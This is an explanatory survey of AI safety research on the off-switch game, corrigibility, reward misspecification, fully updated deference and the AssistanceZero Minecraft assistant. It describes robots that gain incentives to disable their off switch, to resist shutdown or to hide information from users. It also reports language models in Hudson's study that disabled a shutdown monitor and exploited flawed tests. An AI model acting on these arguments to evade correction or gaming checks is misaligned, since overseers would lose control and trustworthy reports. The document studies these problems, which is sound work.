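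Real people don't make every kind of mistake equally often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is noisily rational and so errs mostly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

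Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. The human has only two options, so any kind of irrationality comes down to a probability of choosing the wrong one. The robot's best choice then depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each of those cases. In the example, let *e₁* be the chance that the owner keeps papers that are rubbish, and *e₂* the chance that they throw out papers they need. Waiting is worth 9(1 − e₁) − 2e₂, so the robot asks as long as

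9e₁ + 2e₂ < 2

If the owner carelessly approves everything, asking is worth 7, the same as acting. But asking is worse than acting if an overcautious owner catches every bad plan and also blocks more than 22% of the good ones. Blocking good plans (*e₁*) matters more here because good plans are much more common. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises Wängberg and colleagues' version as artificial and points out that its robot does not learn the human's preferences.

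### When the robot is too sure

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. This table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and varies the robot's probability that the papers are rubbish:

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Gain from asking a rational owner | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2% |
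| 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, acting and asking are both worth 10 if the owner is perfectly rational, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, asking is worth less. A robot that is certain what its owner wants, and knows the owner can make mistakes, therefore has an incentive to disable its switch.

The sizes of the gains and losses matter too. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Like the robot with the papers, Rob is 90% sure the action is good. But the bad outcomes lose only 5 on average and the good ones gain 45, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more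 than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

Neth explains that this is consistent with the rule that free information can't hurt, because deferring is different from learning. The rule applies to someone who hears the information and then chooses freely, whereas in the off-switch game the human's "no" is final. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are misleading and she says no. Rob should then think there is only a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, but the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that booking is still worth about 2.8 in expectation. If Rob were free to choose, listening to Alice would do no harm, but Rob would book the hotel anyway, so she would not have an off switch.

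A robot can hear a person's answer correctly and still be misled, because people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Designers could try to build a robot that ignores this possibility, but Neth expects such a robot to be bad at any task that requires understanding people. The theorem also assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems. Some designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a robot can also have reason to avoid information, because the information might mislead it.

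Neth accepts that overruling Alice is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't write down the right objective. If the robot defers only when its prior is good, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the robot's model of the reward can also remove its incentive to obey.

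Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what happens when a robot gets noisy evidence of what the human wants and then plays the game. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of that evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing an action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's verdict is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

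### Many rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) drops these assumptions. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and in the first the robot proposes an idea and the human tells it to switch off. The robot learns that the idea was bad, but it has 99 rounds left and other ideas to try. Switching off would end the game, so its best plan is to disobey, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose something else in the next. One fix is to let the human also say "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on". If the human could have said "wait" but chose "switch off", the robot can conclude that none of its other ideas are worth trying either.

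Longer games also make human error more likely, because people find it harder to judge a plan with many steps. The robot can reduce these errors by asking about each small step separately, but each question takes up the human's time. If the time spent on a question about the papers is worth *c*, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e* − *c*. With an error rate of 10%, the robot asks only if *c* is less than 0.9. Freedman and Gleave describe an assistant that checks whether it should switch off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a sofa cushion. It would hardly ever do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. The best robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when it is not quite certain.

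Freedman and Gleave do not think this is necessarily dangerous. The disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and trying to define how much is enough. A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are safe to approve. For example, someone approving each bit a computer sends over the internet would have no idea what the whole message would do.

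### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the games so far, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. A capable AI system will probably know things its user doesn't, because it may have read far more or have access to more sensors. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation. They found that even a perfectly rational human can then get a better result, on average, from a robot that sometimes acts without giving them the chance to switch it off.

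In their File Deletion Game, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job. It is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

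| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The person has to answer without knowing which kind it is. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person says no. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person says yes. The code runs in the two version 2.0 cases, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

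Suppose the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. The person gives the same answers as before. Legacy code now runs on both versions, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other joint plan does as well. An assistant that never asked would earn only 1/2. Asking about modern code helps because the person prevents the crash, but asking about legacy code hurts because the person blocks it on the version where it works and allows it on the version where it doesn't.

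If the assistant could also tell the person which kind of code it had, always asking would again be an optimal plan. The person would approve only the two matching combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. The original off-switch game is the first case, since only the human has private information.

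### Telling the human more can make the robot ask less

It would be natural to expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show with a variant of the game that this isn't always so. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
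| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the person can see only the first digit of the version number. They say no if it is a 1, because the average value of that code is negative, and yes if it is a 2. The assistant does best by always asking, which earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Asking about type A is worthwhile because a "no" on both 1.0 and 1.1 gives up a gain of 1 but avoids a loss of 2.

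Now the person can see the full version number. On version 1.1, the code is worth (−2 + 3)/2 = ½ on average, so they switch to saying yes. If the assistant still always asked, the pair would earn 7/6. But asking about type A is now counterproductive, because the person blocks it on version 1.0, where it would gain 1, and approves it on version 1.1, where it loses 2. The pair earns more, 4/3, if the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The extra information made the person's decisions better overall but worse for type A, so the assistant stopped asking about that type.

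Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send the human more messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one additional message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. In all these cases, new information or messages let the players choose more precisely when the action should happen, and the most valuable choice may require more asking or less. Extra information therefore has no consistent effect on how often the assistant defers, though it never lowers the players' expected payoff when both follow the best joint plan.

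These effects also occur when the human infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask, so they do not depend on clever coordination. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff.

### Helping by hiding

A robot that shares the human's goals may also have reasons to control what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three reasons why a perfectly aligned assistant might interfere with the human's observations. The paper counts an action as interference if it gives the human less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given.

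One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, but only the assistant knows that some of them won't work with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the user can pick any version that remains. A user who doesn't know why versions are missing loses information, but one who knows the assistant's policy can tell that the remaining versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the user and the assistant in which the assistant does not interfere with the user's information, provided that what the user can infer from knowing the assistant's policy is counted.

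Another reason is to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers that differ only in the brand of their processor, which the user cares about slightly. Later, the assistant will have to choose for them between an ordinary computer and one built around graphics chips, a difference they care about a lot. The user picks the better option each time without trying to send a signal. By making one of the computers in the first choice look like it is built around graphics chips, the assistant can learn which kind the user prefers. It could ask instead, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions, and constant questions would burden the user.

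Finally, more information can lead people to make worse choices. In one example, a user must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. A noisily rational user with β = 1 picks it 98% of the time and earns about 3.93. With the manual, the user earns about 6.99 when the better setting is worth 7, but only 0.73 when it is worth 1, because they then choose wrongly 27% of the time. The average is 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. This result depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on real users.

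In a simulated shopping game with five products, the user and the assistant each knew different things about the products, and the assistant could hide some of them. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, so that it made the choice itself. With a more rational user, hiding too many products wasted what the user knew. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff.

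An assistant in that position never needs to hide anything, and it may even have a reason to reveal its own failures. In another example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no logs by default, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without logs, the user's best choice is not to run it, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth ½ on average. Under RLHF, a system may instead get better ratings by hiding its error messages.

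### Whether the robot is at fault

When assistants in these examples bypass or mislead the human, they do so because it raises the human's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, for two reasons. Designers should understand what makes a system avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good in a given case. And the payoff in the model may leave out some of what a person wants, so a plan that maximises it may not be best for them. For example, someone might want an assistant to ask before running code on their computer, even if asking makes mistakes more likely. Garber and colleagues advise designers to weigh the payoff against deference for each use, and warn that simple measures such as better informing the human can backfire. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* removes the trade-off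 between payoff and deference by ranking deference above the task.

Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, since in every case they study the assistant interferes for the human's benefit. They avoid calling it deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs from what it shows. Real users may not know the policy, and real assistants may also hide things for bad reasons. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them. With the CUDA list, the assistant could say that it had left out the incompatible versions and offer to show them.

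## A robot whose assumptions about the human are wrong

The robots in the off-switch game do not know the human's preferences, but they start with the right list of possibilities and a correct model of how the human's decisions depend on those preferences. In practice, designers have to supply both, and an error in either is called *misspecification*. A misspecified robot can be uncertain about its goal, update its beliefs correctly and still refuse to switch off.

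### A plus sign in place of a minus

Carey demonstrates this with a series of small games. In the simplest, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot makes the final choice. Nine robots in ten have the right formula. The tenth has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ:

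| | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, faulty robot's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ and learns about θ from the human's recommendations, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected total. The human can never gain more than 2 in any other game. Even if all the other games go as well as possible, the expected total is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

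Adding an off switch would not change the faulty robot's behavior. Suppose the robot must pass a point where the human can order it to shut down, and shutting down is worth 0. In the off-switch game, a robot obeys because the order is evidence that its plan is bad. The faulty robot thinks its plan is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both values are above 0, so it prefers its plan whatever it believes about θ, and it ignores the order.

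The programmers could instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, whatever it calculates. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where it would receive the order, the faulty robot takes that route, which brings back the loss of 2.5.

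Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too and the human gets nothing. The second, *utility indifference*, gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to earn by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but the robot will avoid the switch if doing so gains it a little, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

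The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to these games because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Because of the sign error, the robot never considers the true hypothesis, so no amount of evidence can correct the error. Carey argues that some error of this kind is realistic, and that an off switch is meant for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the robot's way of classifying actions all being right. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. Nine years later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result as a limit on CIRL's case for deference.

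### Wanting tea or choosing badly

A programmer might find a wrong sign by reading the code, but a robot that learns from behaviour can end up with a reversed reward even if the code has no bugs.

Suppose a robot's owner usually drinks tea. They may prefer tea, or they may prefer coffee and tend to choose badly. In the formula for noisily rational choice, someone who gets 2 points from tea and 1 from coffee picks tea 73% of the time if β is 1. Someone who gets 1 point from tea and 2 from coffee, but whose β is −1, picks the worse option more often. They choose tea with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), which is also 73%. Reversing both the preferences and β leaves every probability the same, so the robot can't tell these two people apart by watching more mornings, or by watching them choose between cake and fruit if those preferences are reversed too. Designers in this field usually avoid the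 problem by assuming that β is positive.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Every reward function fits, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into π. Whatever the robot does, its regret under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the worst possible. This is true even if the robot has watched the person long enough to predict them perfectly.

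When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. These three contain almost nothing else:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
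|---|---|
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | Follows π regardless of reward |
| Exactly what they do (1 point for following π, 0 otherwise) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anything but what they do (−1 for following π, 0 otherwise) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three are therefore among the simplest explanations, and none is useful. A robot that accepted the middle one would think that its owner wanted every slip and bad habit. A sensible explanation needs more detail, because a full account of the planner would have to include facts about human biases. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Once someone has written the sensible explanation, they can produce its exact opposite with only a few more characters, by putting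 a minus sign in front of the reward and making the planner reverse it again.

These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones. Their evidence is the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. They still think the problem might be solvable, because people judge what others want all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A robot given a small set of these assumptions might be able to learn the rest from data.

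### How far the human model can be off

Any assumptions designers choose will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a small error in the human model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

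Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A robot that assumes people always choose optimally can't tolerate any. A robot that assumes noisy rationality can still identify the best course of action if people take the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities, but it may get the rest of the ranking wrong. Suppose someone likes coffee best, then tea, then cocoa, but the cocoa is at eye level and the tea is at the back of the cupboard. They choose coffee 60% of the time, cocoa 30% and tea 10%. The robot correctly infers that they like coffee best, but makes cocoa instead of tea when the coffee runs out. It is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if the person really is noisily rational, though it can be wrong about β.

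Neither model is robust to errors in the discount factor γ or in the robot's beliefs about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in γ, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

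Suppose, for example, that a person loses 900 points by going into a side room and gains 1,000 by coming out one round later. If the person's γ is 0.9, the trip is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so these points don't affect what the person does. A robot that assumes a γ of 0.91 calculates −900 + 910 = 10 and expects anyone with this reward function to keep going in and out of the room. When the person doesn't, the robot rules out the true reward function and may settle on one in which going in loses 910 points. If everything else in the person's life is worth a point or two, this 10-point error outweighs all of it, and larger amounts for going in and coming out would make the error larger.

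A robot can also go wrong when people with opposite preferences behave almost identically. With β at 1, someone who gets 1.01 points from coffee and 1 from tea chooses coffee 50.25% of the time, and someone with the reverse preferences chooses it 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed frequencies could make a robot mistake one for the other. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, this is the largest possible error because the rankings are opposite, although the person would lose only 0.01 points per cup.

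These are worst cases. Real preferences may not include huge rewards that almost cancel out, and a robot that ruled out such reward functions could be less sensitive to γ. But its designers would have to be sure they had not ruled out the true reward function.

### When the robot has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's verdict. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that an advanced AI system would have a better option than obeying the verdict. The alignment encyclopedia Arbital's article *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

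Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a robot that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue paperclips are wrong and now has even odds on the other two. Suppose that making the right product is worth 1, and that people left to themselves would achieve 60% of what the robot could. Its options are then worth:

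| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Switch to red paperclips, or to yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Let the programmer switch it off | 0.6 |
| Stay on, find out which theory is right, then act on it | Almost 1 |

The argument for deference is that shutting down is the robot's best option, but this is true only if the last row is left out. When the row is included, the robot does better to resist the programmer, study people until it knows the answer, and then carry on alone. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

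This might be harmless if one of the three theories is right, because the robot would end up doing what people want. If none of them is right, evidence can make a robot more and more confident in a false theory. Suppose the household robot considers only "coffee lover" and "tea lover", with β at 1. The owner would prefer juice, but the kitchen has none, so they take whichever jar is nearer. Over 100 mornings they have 60 coffees and 40 teas. Each coffee multiplies the odds on "coffee lover" by e, or about 2.72, and each tea divides them by the same amount. The robot ends up with odds of e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, on "coffee lover".

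Making the robot believe that it can't learn the right answer by watching people wouldn't solve the problem. The robot defers because it thinks people's actions are connected to the right answer, so if it sees no connection, it has no reason to let them take over. Uncertainty that no observation can remove doesn't help either, because a robot that pursues the average of the remaining theories effectively has a fixed goal.

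The Arbital article suggests that the robot would need to believe that its reasoning will go wrong even after it accounts for that belief. It compares this to a puzzle from decision theory, *Death in Damascus*, in which Death correctly predicts which of two cities someone will flee to and waits for them there. Whichever city they choose, they then have reason to think they should have chosen the other. The article leaves open whether a theory that handles this puzzle could also produce a robot that accepts shutdown.

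### Broader priors and better human models

Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied to the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the robot in the paperclip story could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a prior probability of zero. With a broad prior, he says, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning, even if it is still uncertain, when it expects further evidence to be worth less than what it would give up to get it.

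A broad prior that included juice would help the household robot, but it would not help in the side-room example, where the true reward function is already on the robot's list but an error in the human model makes the robot rule it out. Carey adds that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values takes far too much computation. Designers would have to use approximations, which could bring back the errors the broad prior was meant to prevent.

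Russell also points out that "stay on and keep observing" is a plan, which the robot could propose to the human like any other. If it isn't sure that the human would agree, it has a reason to ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it. This fits the disobedient robots that Freedman and Gleave described, which mostly paused or looked for more information. But a robot that puts the odds at 485 million to one in favor of the wrong theory will treat an objection as the human's mistake.

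Russell's third reply is that small errors are tolerable. If the robot maximises a reward that is 0.1% different from the true one, people still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This is convincing if the 0.1% measures lost value, but the same conclusion doesn't follow from a 0.1% error in the human model, since Skalse and Abate showed that tiny errors in that model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of people that it can't correct.

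Designers could also give the robot several kinds of evidence, as Skalse and Abate suggest. If the owner keeps drinking coffee out of habit but writes "juice" on the shopping list, the robot can tell from the conflict that its theories are missing something. The robot still needs an assumption about how shopping lists relate to what people want. People's statements about themselves are also an imperfect guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people rate their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

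Another approach is to model human mistakes more carefully. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested this with simulated people who were still finding out which options they liked. A robot that ignored this learning and assumed they chose almost optimally left them worse off than no help in almost every case. A robot that expected them to learn generally did better, even if it had the wrong idea of how they learned. The robot helped every kind of imperfect learner in the test when it simply assumed that people usually choose what has worked best so far and occasionally try something at random. With other wrong assumptions, it sometimes failed to help. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite similar results for IRL, where better human models reduced large errors in the inferred reward. Researchers have also tried to learn the human model from data.

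A robot could also check its own model. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should follow orders for a trial period and compare them with its predictions. If its predictions were poor, it would keep following orders permanently. The household robot might notice its error this way, because a coffee lover with β at 1 should have chosen coffee about 73 times, not 60. Carey describes a robot that would pass the check and still fail. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, records both under the same name and always performs the bad one. During the trial, the human chooses the good action every time and the robot predicts this perfectly. Afterwards, the robot performs the bad one, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the good action.

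Better priors, more evidence and better models of the human make a serious error less likely, but they don't give the robot a reason to obey if such an error remains, which is when people would most need the off switch.

### Obedience that does not depend on uncertainty

Some recent designs give the robot a separate reason to obey. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but argues that uncertainty is not enough. "Non-Archimedean" means that some goals outrank others so completely that no amount of the lesser goal can make up for a loss in the greater one. Nayebi uses a similar ranking to put obedience first. The assistant has five goals, in this order:

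1. wait for the human's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that close off future options
5. do the task

The assistant's total score is a weighted sum of its scores for each goal, with much larger weights for the goals at the top. Suppose the task is worth between −60 and 60 points and has a weight of 1, and waiting for approval, the top goal, has a weight of 100. Acting without approval changes the approval score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 200, and it can improve the task score by at most 120. With this design, Carey's faulty robot would wait for approval even though it thought the risky action was worth 54.

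Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for this assistant is always to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth, whatever each player can see and even if the human makes mistakes. If the assistant learns its scores from data and gets them slightly wrong, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error. A sign error in the task score would therefore be much less dangerous than one in the score for waiting. The proof that people benefit from the assistant also assumes a vigilant human, one who says no whenever they expect the action to do more harm than shutting down. And the assistant asks about every action, which brings back the problem of constant questions.

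The results for many rounds are more limited. They apply only when any new agents the assistant creates have the same five goals and the gaps between the weights exceed an amount that grows with the discount factor, γ. Given how Nayebi defines the weights, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the assistant must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. That excludes most assistants that plan ahead. The guarantee that people benefit has an even stricter condition, that the assistant's expected task score never falls below the maximum possible for a single round.

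Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach, first published in 2025, which starts with almost any goal and changes the rewards so that the agent accepts correction. In one example, an agent has to reach a target but may receive a shutdown order on the way. It can press a button that blocks such orders, which takes a little time. Hudson first gives the agent a free way to refuse the order. It then has no reason to spend time on the button. Next, Hudson rewards every action as though the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, δ, if it accepts:

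new reward = (expected value of the action if the agent refuses) + (δ if it accepts)

Suppose the target is worth 10, the button costs 1, an order comes half the time and δ is 0.1:

| Action | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept orders | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button and refuse orders | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept orders | 9 | 9.1 |

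The agent's best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept any order. It gets its reward as soon as it chooses and ignores all later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. Hudson proves that the agent performs no worse with the new goal until a correction arrives, and that no other goal that makes it accept correction leads to better performance on the original task. The proof covers goals that don't directly reward the agent for keeping its goal. It also assumes that the agent's goal doesn't affect how the rest of the world responds to its actions. To ensure that any new agents it creates also accept correction, designers need to know which actions would create agents that don't.

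In a simulated version of the example, agents trained with the new reward usually behaved as intended, while those trained by standard methods almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed this plan. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when Hudson told them they could, but only 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal instead. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, because the transformation makes a model accept correction without improving its original goal. Hudson tested the transformation on language models only through prompts, and expects training to make it more reliable.

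Hudson's method does not need the robot to be right about what people want, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference. But it doesn't fully solve Carey's problem of the robot that can use the switch's parts for something else. The method removes the robot's incentive to try to avoid shutdown, but the robot will still take the switch apart if doing so is useful for its task. Hudson acknowledges that robots may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel for corrections always has a downside for the robot. Nayebi's second goal directly penalises damage to the switch, provided the robot can predict which actions would stop the switch from working.

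## An assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft

Most solved assistance games are tiny. The cooking games had up to six recipes, and the block game had two shapes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. It appears to be the largest assistance game for which anyone has trained an assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published more than a year later, still tests its method on the block game with two shapes.

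### A house that only the human can see

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. In each time step, the human and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but players can reach only nearby cells, so only a small share are available at any moment. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

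The reward parameter θ is the blueprint of a house, taken from a collection of houses that people built for an earlier study. The human sees the blueprint as a transparent outline laid over the world, while the assistant sees only the world and the human's actions in it.

The reward depends on the *edit distance*, which is the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current world into the blueprint. Both players gain a point when an action lowers the distance by one and lose a point when an action raises it by one. Suppose the blueprint has a glass window in a cell that is currently empty, and the assistant puts wood there. Someone now has to break the wood and place the glass, so the distance for that cell rises from 1 to 2.

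The assistant can give some kinds of help while knowing very little about the house. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the human has marked the outline. It needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

### Why the assistant first learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues start with a fixed model of how the human plays, so the assistant has to solve a POMDP. They first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden, the assistant built 0% of the house, and the simulated human needed 203 actions, compared with 200 when building alone.

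A short calculation shows what went wrong. If a block matches the blueprint with probability *p*, placing it is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative unless *p* is above ½. An untrained assistant chooses cells and block types almost at random, so it loses a point for nearly every block it places, and it loses none by doing nothing. To do better, it would have to learn to predict the house, but the reward is a poor guide because even a sensible block with a *p* of 0.8 loses a point one time in five. The reward also includes points from the human's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. The clearest pattern early in training is that building loses points, so the assistant stops building before it has learned to predict anything.

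Adding a training term that encouraged the assistant to place correct blocks and rewarding it only for its own actions raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second change could be dangerous because the players no longer share a reward. The assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the house and planning ahead

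The AssistanceZero algorithm learns to predict the house separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess. A chess program can look ahead because the rules determine what each move does and who has won. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the blueprint. The assistant therefore needs a neural network that predicts both. The network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

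- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for each cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

During training, the assistant chooses its actions by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. Each simulation has five steps:

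1. Choose an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state of the world, and use the predicted house to estimate the reward.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search, then add the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
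5. Use the total to update the average value of each action along the way.

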